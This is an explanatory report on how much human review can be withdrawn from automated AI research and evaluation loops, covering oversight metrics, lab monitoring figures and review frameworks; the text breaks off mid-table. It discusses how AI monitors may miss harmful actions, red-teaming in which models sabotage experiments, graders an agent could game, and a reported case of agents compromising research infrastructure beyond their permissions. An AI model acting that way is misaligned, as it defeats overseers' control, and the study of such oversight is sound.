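# How Much Human Oversight Can Be Removed from Automated Research and Evaluation, and How to Measure It

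## What automated research and evaluation loops are, and what people do in them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can search files, write and run programs, and act on the results over many steps. Research groups use agents in two kinds of repeated process. In an automated research loop, agents propose ideas, run experiments, analyse the results and use them to choose the next experiment. In an automated evaluation loop, software or an AI model generates test cases, runs a system on them, grades the outputs and reports the scores. People used to do all of this work, and how far they can withdraw depends on what they contributed at each step.

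### A research loop, step by step

A machine learning researcher working by hand might have started with a small question, such as whether a language model answers more accurately if its developers first delete duplicate documents from its training data. She read earlier papers, compared the question with others she might pursue, and decided it was worth the computing time. Then she designed the experiment, choosing which model to train with and without the duplicates, how many times to repeat each run, which test to use, and what result would count against the idea. She wrote and debugged the code, often noticing oddities in the data along the way, and launched the run. For large runs, this meant spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure, and sometimes intervening during the run (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). She plotted the results,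 rechecked any that looked too good, and judged whether the difference was real. Finally, she wrote the paper, and other researchers reviewed it.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, by Lu, Lu and colleagues, describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, plots and analyses data, writes the manuscript and reviews its own paper. People still had a part in the first release. Sakana AI, the company that developed the system, says it supplied a code template, such as a simple program for training a small language model, for the system to build on.

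*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found at least one disclosed point of human input in 21 of them. A person might supply a topic, a code template or a baseline paper to improve on, or might approve individual steps. The survey tabulates ten systems as representative. In only two of these, one from chemistry and one from materials science, does a person approve the work step by step. In the other eight, people contribute at the start or not at all.

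The loop closes when one result determines what the system tries next. By the survey's coding, nine of the 24 systems reached this stage, but seven of them relied on an internal score or an automated reviewer's verdict. Only one, a materials platform older than language-model agents, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment. These labels are rough, since a second coder, working from abstracts alone, agreed on the autonomy level for only five of ten sampled systems. Still, they point to an easily overlooked part of the researcher's job in the example, which was deciding whether her result was a good enough reason to run the next experiment.

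### An evaluation loop, step by step

In manual evaluation, experts wrote or selected the test cases and chose the measure of success. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and simulated agents, notes that this approach takes expert time and limits how much a test covers and how quickly people can update it. Someone then ran the system on the cases, playing the user when a test needed a conversation. Graders marked the outputs against a marking scheme, and an analyst averaged the marks, looked at the strange cases and wrote the report.

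*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates most of that sequence. It is a tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for measuring how often a model shows an unwanted behaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions. One agent expands a researcher's description of the behaviour into a detailed account of what to look for. Another step generates scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. An agent then plays out each scenario with the model under test, simulating the user and any tools. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

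The main metric is the elicitation rate, the fraction of transcripts that score 7 or more. The developers tested 16 models on four behaviours for the published results, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each pairing of model and behaviour, for a total of 19,200 transcripts. The main chart shows 64 averages, one for each pairing.

People still specify what to test and check the judge. A researcher describes the behaviour, generates sample tests and checks whether they capture what she meant, which Gupta and colleagues describe as the most hands-on phase. While building the judge, the developers also read transcripts and corrected its instructions. They then scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with the model's. The best judge model ranked the transcripts much as the people did, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is useful evidence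 about the judge, but the developers had tuned its instructions partly on that same model's mistakes.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, divides the work similarly. Four of its six stages can run automatically because each is a calculation on a table of scores. Domain experts set the metrics and marking schemes in the first stage, and the last stage also needs them. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) automates more of the day-to-day running. Its pipeline evaluated 19 agents in about two to seven minutes each, with nobody intervening on individual items. A second model rechecks a sample of the first model's work.

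The research and evaluation loops can also be combined. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test for agents that make scientific discoveries from data, is designed so that an agent receives its scores, revises its research procedure and runs again without a person handling each case. Its developers regard the score from a single run as noisy and recommend feeding back averages over repeated runs. They had not yet compared the automated grader with human experts. Averaging reduces noise but does not correct a grader that consistently rewards the wrong thing, and in a combined loop the agent would revise its research to score higher with that grader.

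### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define a person or organisation as having oversight of a research process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. By this definition, oversight is limited when a manager approves code she cannot follow, or when an expert sees what is wrong with an experiment but has no authority to stop it.

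They use this definition to explain how oversight can fall short. Suppose a team's agents make 200 code changes a week, and 50 of those alter how the team computes its results and so need a careful reading. Those 50 readings are the oversight demand. The team's two qualified engineers have time for 30, which is its oversight capacity. Because of a deadline they manage only 20, which is the oversight achieved. The oversight gap is demand minus achievement, here 30 unread changes. Hiring a third engineer would raise capacity, but it would close the gap only if the engineers did the extra reading. Real oversight capacity is harder to count because it includes expertise and monitoring tools as well as hours.

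More automation might shrink that gap, and Chan and colleagues give several reasons. Agents that take over routine coding free researchers to spend time on review. Agents also leave logs, written reasoning and intermediate files, so an auditor can inspect their work more closely than a human colleague's. Continuous monitoring is feasible for software, though few people would accept it for themselves. AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the need for oversight.

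They also give reasons, at least as concrete, why automation could make oversight harder. Agents work quickly and produce more code, experiments and decisions to review. Their results may be harder to understand, for instance if they rest on unfamiliar mathematics. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the close familiarity with a codebase that lets them notice errors. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision. Researchers can also spend the time they save on more research instead of more review.

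The argument from logs is the weakest of the hopeful ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's records are dense, long and produced faster than a person can meaningfully read them. A log adds nothing to oversight achieved if nobody reads it. If another model reads it, the benefit depends on how well that model finds errors.

There is some evidence for lost familiarity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", though this is only one person's testimony. The paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse afterwards at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Because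 those developers were learners, the result applies only loosely to senior researchers reviewing systems they built themselves. The direction of the overall effect is still an empirical question, so Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking it.

### Four positions a person can occupy

"Human oversight" can refer to quite different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what would happen if the person did nothing.

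A person is a gate if the process stops without their approval. For example, a researcher may have to approve every training run before it starts. This arrangement, usually called human in the loop, gives her the most control over each step, but that control weakens quickly. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

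A person who watches the work and can intervene is a switch, or a human on the loop. The work goes ahead unless she stops it. A system with a gate starts a run only when the researcher clicks "approve", whereas one with a switch might start it in ten minutes unless she clicks "stop". If she is away, the system with a switch can therefore start the run and spend money without her review. Watching also depends on sustained attention, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley showing that such vigilance decays.

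Other people set the goal, the permissions and the marking scheme beforehand, then leave the system to run. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, provided that the person can revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves. In *ProofAgent Harness*, Bousetouane (2026) calls the evaluation version of this role Human-on-the-Bridge. An expert supplies domain knowledge, scoring rules and any specialised test cases before an automated pipeline takes over, because expert review of every transcript, for every version of every agent, is slow, expensive and inconsistent. The weakness of setting everything up beforehand is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.

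The last position belongs to a person who reads only the outcome, such as a finished paper or an average score. She can change the next run, but not the one she is reading about. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance as "over the loop", and warns that such a person sees individual harm late. These two jobs are worth separating because setting limits can prevent an error, whereas reading results can only reveal one that shows up in them.

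A person's position is relative to a particular step. A senior researcher who must sign off on a paper before submission is a gate for publication, but she may have had no part in the forty experiments behind it. Or she may have set the budget and watched one of the runs. We therefore learn little about how a loop is overseen from knowing only that it "has a human in it".

### When oversight is safe to remove

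Discussions of automation often conflate three quantities: how much work the AI does, how much of that work people check, and how well they check it. Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, as of August 2026, is about how much work the AI does. Under the definition of "leads", a person supervises and approves the outputs but, as Bodkin and colleagues note, does not have to understand them. The survey's count of 21 systems with a human entry point does not measure checking, because supplying a topic counts as an entry point.

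The third quantity has the least data. *Agon* (2026), which presents an autonomous research system, observes that developers often refer to the human's role but rarely specify it. Ding and colleagues add that developers seldom say what the person verifies or track that person's accuracy. In drug development, *VITAL* (2026) treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, since workload, incomplete information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

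A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Let agents produce N analyses, of which a fraction p are wrong. People review a share s, chosen at random, and catch a fraction c of the errors in what they review. The number of errors that get past them is

N × p × (1 − s × c).

If 4% of 1,000 analyses are wrong, there are 40 errors. A team that reviews every analysis but catches only 30% of the errors lets 28 through. A team that reviews half of the analyses and catches 80% of the errors in them lets about 24 through, a slightly better result with half as much checking. If the catch rate c is close to zero, removing the reviewers changes almost nothing, so the lack of change isn't evidence that the agents are reliable.

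Oversight can be safely removed from a step if, without it, the rate and severity of escaped errors stay within a stated limit. An escaped error is one that passed every check and came to light later. In the example, dropping review sends all 40 errors on to the next step. If later tests catch 30, 10 escape. A team might accept 10 in 1,000 when each takes an hour of rework. It should not accept them if one could lead the company to train its next model on the wrong data, so the limit has to cover severity as well as frequency. Someone also has to set the limit before looking at the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how far they have automated research but, according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither has proposed a value at which those measures would trigger a limit.

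The criterion counts only the escaped errors that someone later finds, so a low count may mean good work or poor searching. It also ignores how reviewing keeps reviewers practised and informed. Mitchell and colleagues revive Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that the more a system does, the less practised and informed its operators become, and the less ready they are to step in when it fails. Bodkin and colleagues share this worry and propose comprehension audits to test whether the responsible people still understand the work. A team could drop review at a step, stay within its error limit for a year, and by then have nobody who could tell that the agents had started making a new kind of mistake.

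## Recording how much human involvement remains

Before a team cuts any review, it needs a record of what people currently do and how many errors get past them. Take the team whose agents make 200 code changes a week, and whose two engineers read 20 of the 50 that need careful reading. Suppose the engineers stop reading altogether, and the team finds six faulty changes the following month. The team can't tell whether that is better or worse than before unless someone counted the faulty changes that got through while the engineers were still reading. The team would also want to know which changes the engineers chose to read, and how often a reading led them to alter something.

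Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures of this kind about their own research. They give much more detail on how much work AI does than on how well anyone checks it.

### A scale for how much of a task AI performs

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists over sixty tasks that make up AI research. They fall into six categories, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is too broad to be useful here, with tasks such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's tasks are narrower, and it split a task in two wherever AI might plausibly take over the parts at very different times.

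They then rated each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic writes these ratings as automation levels, AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Works much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
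| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs |
| AL5 | Completes the task end to end | Little or nothing |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether deleting duplicate documents improved a language model. At AL2, she picks the comparison and reads the plotting code that an assistant writes. At AL3, an agent runs the comparison she specified and drafts a paragraph, but she decides whether the difference is real. At AL4, she asks whether the deletion helped, receives a finished analysis, and approves it or sends it back. The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for oversight, because she no longer makes the choices in the analysis and can only judge them afterwards.

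Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. A more serious weakness for a baseline is that a level describes the person's role but not how carefully they perform it. One researcher may rerun an analysis before approving it, while another approves it after reading the first line. Both tasks count as AL4, although the second is effectively AL5.

Definitions of level 5, the top of the scale, also differ. Epoch's wording allows "little or no human involvement". Anthropic's version is stricter. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes it as a system identifying a problem, working out what to do about it, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it with no person involved. If somebody glances at the final output, the task might rate a 5 under Epoch's wording and a 4 under Anthropic's. A team should decide how to rate such cases before it takes the baseline, and then keep to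 that rule.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic used the scale to build its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. Claude "led" 26% of the company's measured AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means working at AL4, with a person still supervising, as Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) explains. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. Anthropic rated none of it at AL5.

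Mint reports that the sample came from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation. Such records cover some work better than others. An agent's work nearly always leaves text behind, but two researchers who decide over lunch to abandon a project may leave no record, which would tend to inflate the AI's share. It is also hard to tell from a message such as "looks good, merging" how closely its author checked the work.

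Weighting can change the result just as much. Suppose a team's week consists of 90 routine log checks at AL4, each worth ten minutes of human work, and ten design decisions at AL2, each worth six hours. AI leads 90% of the tasks, but only 20% of the work when tasks are weighted by human hours (15 of 75). Both figures are correct, but a team that switched from one weighting to the other between readings would record a large change in automation even if its work had stayed the same. Two laboratories can't compare their percentages until both disclose their weights.

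Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. A model that rates such work could overrate its own contribution, or underrate it by mistaking a person's brief approval for close direction. The usual check is to have people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

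The rise from 1% to 26% is more credible than the exact August figure. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a steady bias would affect both figures, and modest rating errors could not produce so large an increase. It is harder to know whether the true August figure was 15% or 35%.

### Human attention in the monitoring figures

Anthropic also published figures on how it checks its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor automatically checked every action on that platform before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

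A separate offline monitor examines transcripts after the agents have acted. Mint reports that the monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases then go to people. Business Today reports that it flags one to two of every thousand transcripts.

If these figures describe the same transcripts, the offline monitor handles between 50 and 100 million a week, and people see about one in every one to two million. Thirty thousand agents working around the clock put in about 5 million hours a week. If a reviewer spends an hour on each of the 50 cases, which is a guess, this channel supplies one hour of human attention for every 100,000 hours of agent work. Even at ten hours per case, it would supply only one hour for every 10,000.

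People at Anthropic do plenty of checking outside this channel when they direct their own agents, approve outputs and read code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck as Claude writes more. The 50 cases are only those the central monitors send to people, so total human oversight is larger by an unknown amount.

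It is tempting to read one block in 47,000 as a sign that the agents behave well. But the rate depends on three unknowns. Let q be the fraction of decisions that are harmful, r the fraction of harmful decisions the monitor catches, and f the fraction of harmless ones it blocks by mistake. Then

block rate = q × r + (1 − q) × f.

Very different values of q, r and f give the same block rate, as these invented cases show for a billion decisions.

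| Situation | Harmful decisions | Share caught | Total blocked | Harmful decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agents, strong monitor | 22,400 | 95% | 21,300 | 1,100 |
| Bad agents, weak monitor | 2,130,000 | 1% | 21,300 | 2,108,700 |
| Harmless agents, jumpy monitor | 0 | – | 21,300 | 0 |

Telling these apart requires measuring the monitor separately. Chan and colleagues propose doing this through oversight red-teaming, in which a company instructs a model to misbehave inside a sealed copy of its research environment, for instance by sabotaging experiments or manipulating results. The percentage of attempts that the company's oversight systems detect is an estimate of r. Chan and colleagues caution that a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

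People could also read a random sample of the decisions that the monitor let through. In the second case above, about one unblocked decision in 470 is harmful, so a sample of 1,400 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful decision. In the first case, it would almost certainly contain none. This works only if the readers can recognise harm. The 50 weekly cases can't serve the same purpose, because an automated ranking selects them and they will never include an error that neither monitor detects.

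According to Engadget, Anthropic has suggested that other laboratories report how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag behaviour. These figures would be useful, but they would not measure a monitor's catch rate.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI instead estimates how often agents finish researchers' tasks without help. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

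The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing inference code, which runs a trained model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments where models are trained and evaluated. The 29% matters for automated evaluation loops because a faulty environment can make every score from it unreliable.

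In its previous report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company explained how it estimated success. An AI classifier judged the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. The analysts grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. They kept only tasks for which the classifier could find a ground-truth outcome, meaning evidence of what happened, and dropped those it was unsure about. They also omitted points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from the main graph.

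In September, OpenAI counted a task as a success even if a researcher had intervened, and reported interventions separately. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. The November headline figure counts only what agents did on their own, so combining the two sets of figures into a single trend would be misleading.

Dropping uncertain cases can make the reported success rate very different from the true one. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks, 600 have a clear outcome, and 300 of those succeed. The reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the other 400 succeeded. The uncertain tasks may well be the ones whose results are hardest to check, which are also the ones where a team most needs to know whether it can stop reviewing. Any baseline that uses this method should include the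 number of excluded tasks.

Researchers also change what they delegate. OpenAI warned that this could account for part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). At OpenAI's own rates, if a team's delegated work is 30% run monitoring and 70% inference code, its agents succeed about 41% of the time. If the mix shifts to 60% and 40%, the success rate rises to about 57% even if the agents haven't improved. A baseline should therefore record the success rate and the number of tasks for each kind of task.

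Even a perfectly accurate success rate does not determine what share of the work people must review. If agents complete 46 of 100 tasks unaided, someone still has to check all 100 to find out which 46, unless the team has a reliable way to sort good work from bad. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

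Researchers have less time to check each hour of their agents' work. iXBT reports that agent use at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running. At the higher rate, one researcher's agents run for about 319 hours in a seven-day week. A researcher who spent a 40-hour week only watching them would have about seven and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

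### Four records of oversight

Neither company's figures show what people do with the time they have. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and four of them would help provide this information. They consider surveys of high-stakes decisions, records of researchers' time and lists of AI permissions the most feasible to start with. Retrospectives on defective work, which come closest to measuring the oversight gap itself, would take the most effort.

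The survey covers decisions such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams, or whether to release a model. For each decision, the people responsible would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged, or raised a risk that changed the decision. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how they oversaw it. A company could add these questions to the form that people already sign before a large run.

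Researchers' answers depend on memory and candour, and they may prefer to understate the AI's part. Even honest researchers can find it hard to say who contributed what. When OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind a recent model came from, one said the main idea was his own but had only started working well after the coding assistant suggested a change, according to Infobae. He could reasonably have credited either himself or the assistant. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey about model use. It judged that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing, the coarseness of the questions and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

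Using software to record researchers' time avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on memory. A program would classify what is on a researcher's screen as, for example, writing code, designing an experiment, prompting an agent or reviewing an agent's output. The company would then report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity and track these shares over the months. Chan and colleagues point out that time is a poor guide to quality, that software cannot detect mental effort or thinking away from the desk, and that shares can change because priorities changed. Staff may also object to being tracked.

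Review time means little without the volume of work under review. If a researcher's reviewing rises from five hours a week to eight while her agents' outputs rise from 20 to 80, the record shows more oversight, but review time per output falls from fifteen minutes to six. Some checking also happens in activities that aren't called review. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments, that attendance fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. A time record would show fewer meetings, but not that an experienced colleague had stopped seeing how other people set up their experiments.

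A permission list records which actions AI systems may take and what human approval, if any, each one needs. A company has to define the actions that matter, collect the current rules from every team, and keep the list up to date. For the team in the running example, it might record that agents may edit analysis code freely but need an engineer's approval to launch a run above a certain cost. The list is the easiest way to see where approval is required. It is less useful for seeing whether the approvals provide real oversight, because an engineer who approves every request within two seconds still satisfies the rule. A broad entry such as "may run commands" can also cover nearly anything.

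Agents can also act outside their permissions, which a list of permissions won't show. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service its training runs depended on. A baseline should therefore include both the list and a log of what agents did and how often people refused a request.

In a retrospective, the company examines a random sample of past AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses or logs of an agent monitoring a training run. For each item, it records whether and how a person reviewed it, whether AI assisted the reviewer, what defects emerged, how serious they were, and when they were found. It then compares defect rates across levels of review. Chan and colleagues warn that reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, that much work is now part human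 and part AI, and that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. Recent work will also appear to have fewer defects than it does, because they have had less time to surface.

Comparing levels of review needs particular care because people tend to review what worries them. Suppose the two engineers read all 50 of the riskiest changes, which contain ten faults, and catch seven. Three faults remain, a rate of 6%. The other 150 changes are routine and go through unread. They contain three faults, a rate of 2%. Review removed seven of the ten faults in the risky changes, but the company's table would show reviewed changes as three times as faulty as unreviewed ones, and a manager might conclude that review does no good. To avoid this, the team can compare changes of similar risk or choose at random which ones to read.

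### Whether any laboratory has set a limit

Bodkin and colleagues' objection that neither company had tied its measures to a limit was only partly true by November 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risk as its models improve, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR studied the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold appears to have "already been crossed". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on November 5 that the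 company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

That threshold applies to the speed of progress, which could double whether review improves or collapses. Neither company appears to have named an automation share, a block rate or a rate of unaided success at which it would restore human review. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work whenever it finds an unacceptable safety risk, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time. It also calls for laws that would make laboratories report such indicators, but reporting an indicator does not commit a company to act on it.

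There are decent reasons not to limit the automation share. The ratings are subjective and each laboratory makes its own, so one close to the limit could start rating borderline tasks as AL3. A high share may also be harmless where checking is good. These objections apply much less to a limit on serious errors that get past every check. The team with 200 changes a week could set such a limit as soon as it has its baseline, by writing down how many faulty changes in a month would make its engineers resume reading the changes.

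## Deciding which steps a person must review

The team with 200 code changes a week now has a baseline and an error limit, but its two engineers can still carefully read only 30 of them. Instead of reading whatever arrives first, they would do better to decide beforehand which steps must wait for an engineer's approval, which to check by sample, and which can run without review. Several frameworks published in 2026 propose where to put these review points. For most of them, the developers haven't measured whether the chosen points catch more errors than others would, but the reasons they give for their choices can be summarized as five questions that a team can ask about any step.

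### Five questions about a step

The easiest steps to automate are those where a machine can verify the result. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review process based on this idea. Researchers would publish structured packages of claims, code and evidence instead of papers. Software would check within seconds that every claim links to an experiment. An AI auditor would then score the argument, and another agent would rerun small versions of the main experiments without seeing the reported numbers. Human reviewers would judge only significance, novelty and taste.

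However, a program checks only what it receives. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes between an author's claim, the artefact the software runs (such as a script or a formal theorem), and the verdict the software returns. Suppose a trial's plan says to analyse every patient, but an agent's script drops those who left early. The statistics package will calculate a correct result for the wrong group. A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it can't check whether the artefact matches the claim.

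*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which its research system compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data, and all eight showed exactly zero bias and zero variance. Software that traces each number to a logged measurement passed the system's paper, because the zeros were real measurements. Another check warned that the conditions were identical, but it could not stop the run, so it did not serve as a review point.

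The second question is whether the team can undo a mistake. It can redraw a wrong plot in a minute, but it cannot recover a week of computing time or fully withdraw a published claim. Good engineering makes more steps reversible. AutoResearchClaw runs experiments in a sealed container with the network switched off, and other pipelines save their state after each stage so a team can restart from the point of failure. A person can check such steps after they run, although the team can only undo a mistake if somebody notices it.

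A team should also ask how much later work depends on the step. Liu, Pei and colleagues choose which claims to test partly by counting how many other claims depend on them. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, give an example from systematic reviews, which collect and combine the research on a question. If their automated pipeline wrongly excludes a trial during screening, every later analysis will lack that trial, and nothing in those analyses will show that it is missing.

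The system's uncertainty is harder to use. In meta-pipe, one model screens each abstract twice, and a person steps in if agreement between the two passes falls below a kappa of 0.60, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Lin and Yeh point out that this measures stability, not accuracy. The two passes will agree perfectly if the model misreads an eligibility rule the same way both times. High confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip human review, although low confidence is still a good reason to require it.

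Finally, sometimes only the responsible person knows what she meant. Eigner and colleagues gave their system the statement that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the statement is false if its author meant exactly 0.37 and true if she was rounding. The system ran both readings and one other claim through three mathematical tools in about a minute and a half. Two of the tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, and the third was inconclusive, but none could determine which reading the author intended.

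Eigner and colleagues also cite a proof by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that no algorithm can always tell whether a formal translation is faithful to the original text. This supports human review less than it sounds, because an algorithm might still succeed in nearly every practical case, and the proof gives no reason to think that people would do better on the rest. The 0.37 example is a better argument for human review, because the author has information that the sentence leaves out.

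### How errors compound from step to step

Lin and Yeh's pipeline has ten stages. If each is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Four reviews in ten would contain an error somewhere, even though every stage looks reliable on its own.

Lin and Yeh say that this figure substantially overstates the problem, partly because people correct some of the errors. If reviewers at five of the stages catch 80% of the errors, those stages are right 99% of the time, and the chance of an error-free run rises to 0.99⁵ × 0.95⁵, or about 74%. Ordinary statistical software runs some stages, so those stages add no language-model errors. Many mistakes also do limited damage. If a review of 40 trials wrongly omits one small trial, it may well reach the same conclusion.

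Errors can also cluster. Suppose each of ten stages is 95% accurate. If one review in twenty is so confusing that every stage fails on it, and there are no other errors, 95% of reviews are clean. If no two errors fall in the same review, only 50% are clean. A team should therefore measure the accuracy of whole runs as well as of single stages.

In other situations, 60% is too high. A research loop uses each result to choose the next experiment, so it repeats the whole chain. Over three rounds, the chance that every step is right falls to about 21%. A stage may also do worse in use than in testing, because its real inputs are messier.

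Automated checks can also miss the same errors. Suppose an analysis is wrong 5% of the time, and two automated checks each miss 20% of the errors. If their misses are independent, an error gets past both checks in 0.2% of analyses. If they miss the same errors, that rises to 1%, five times as often. Testing each check alone would not reveal the difference. A mistake in the question itself is so dangerous because every later check may rely on that question and miss the same error.

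### Fixed points, triggers and preparation

The frameworks differ on what should prompt a person to step in. Lin and Yeh set five points in advance and stop the pipeline at each one. At four of them, a person defines the scope of the review, settles screening disagreements, chooses the type of statistical analysis, and rates the certainty of the evidence. For the fifth, the text lists interpreting the results, but the table of stages lists checking flagged data. Elsewhere, Lin and Yeh also require a person to review the search strategy and the assessments of bias in each trial. Following every instruction would mean stopping at eight points instead of five, so anyone adopting such a framework should first write out the full list.

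Eigner and colleagues also fix the points at which a person reviews the work, but they put them before and after an automatic run so that a large batch can proceed unattended. Their design is meant for cases like OpenAI's release of 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. Before the run, a person states the claims, what would count as success, and any reading that matters. After the tools finish, she reviews how they interpreted each claim. An audit then lists mismatches between the claims and what the tools checked, and she decides whether to retry, accept the mismatch with a label, change the claim openly, or stop. Finally, she accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms who contributed what.

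With hundreds of claims, she cannot read everything at the second point. Eigner and colleagues suggest that she look at claims that have two possible readings, that get conflicting results from the tools, or that the tools refute or cannot settle. She can spend less time on a claim that different kinds of tools have proved, but only if a plain-language restatement of each check exactly matches the original claim.

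Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, relies more on triggers. An agent would stop for review when it moves from exploring to testing a hypothesis, when its confidence drops below a set level, when it has used a certain amount of computing time, or when its outputs look unusual. Mo also proposes three levels of review: software checks consistency, format and basic statistics; people read a random sample plus anything flagged; and, for high-stakes claims, people review everything. An agent with a long record of verified work in one field would get lighter oversight there, but not in a new field.

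In Bousetouane's ProofAgent Harness, which tests AI agents by putting them under pressure in conversation, an expert does most of the human work during setup. Afterwards, the report flags severe failures, disagreements between the automated graders, and suspiciously high and uniform scores. People can inspect these cases, but the pipeline does not pause for their review.

Bousetouane's experiments show a risk of relying on flags. He compared a small grading model with large ones across eight pairings of an agent and a field of work. In seven, the overall scores differed by at most 0.4 on a ten-point scale. In the eighth, a customer-support agent scored 9.0 with the small model and 6.6 with the large one. A team that used the small model and reviewed only low scores would probably have passed that agent without review. Bousetouane never varied what people did, so his experiments provide no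 evidence that preparation can replace later review. His company maintains the tool.

| Framework | When a person acts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| meta-pipe, by Lin and Yeh | At fixed gates during the work | A system description with no validation data |
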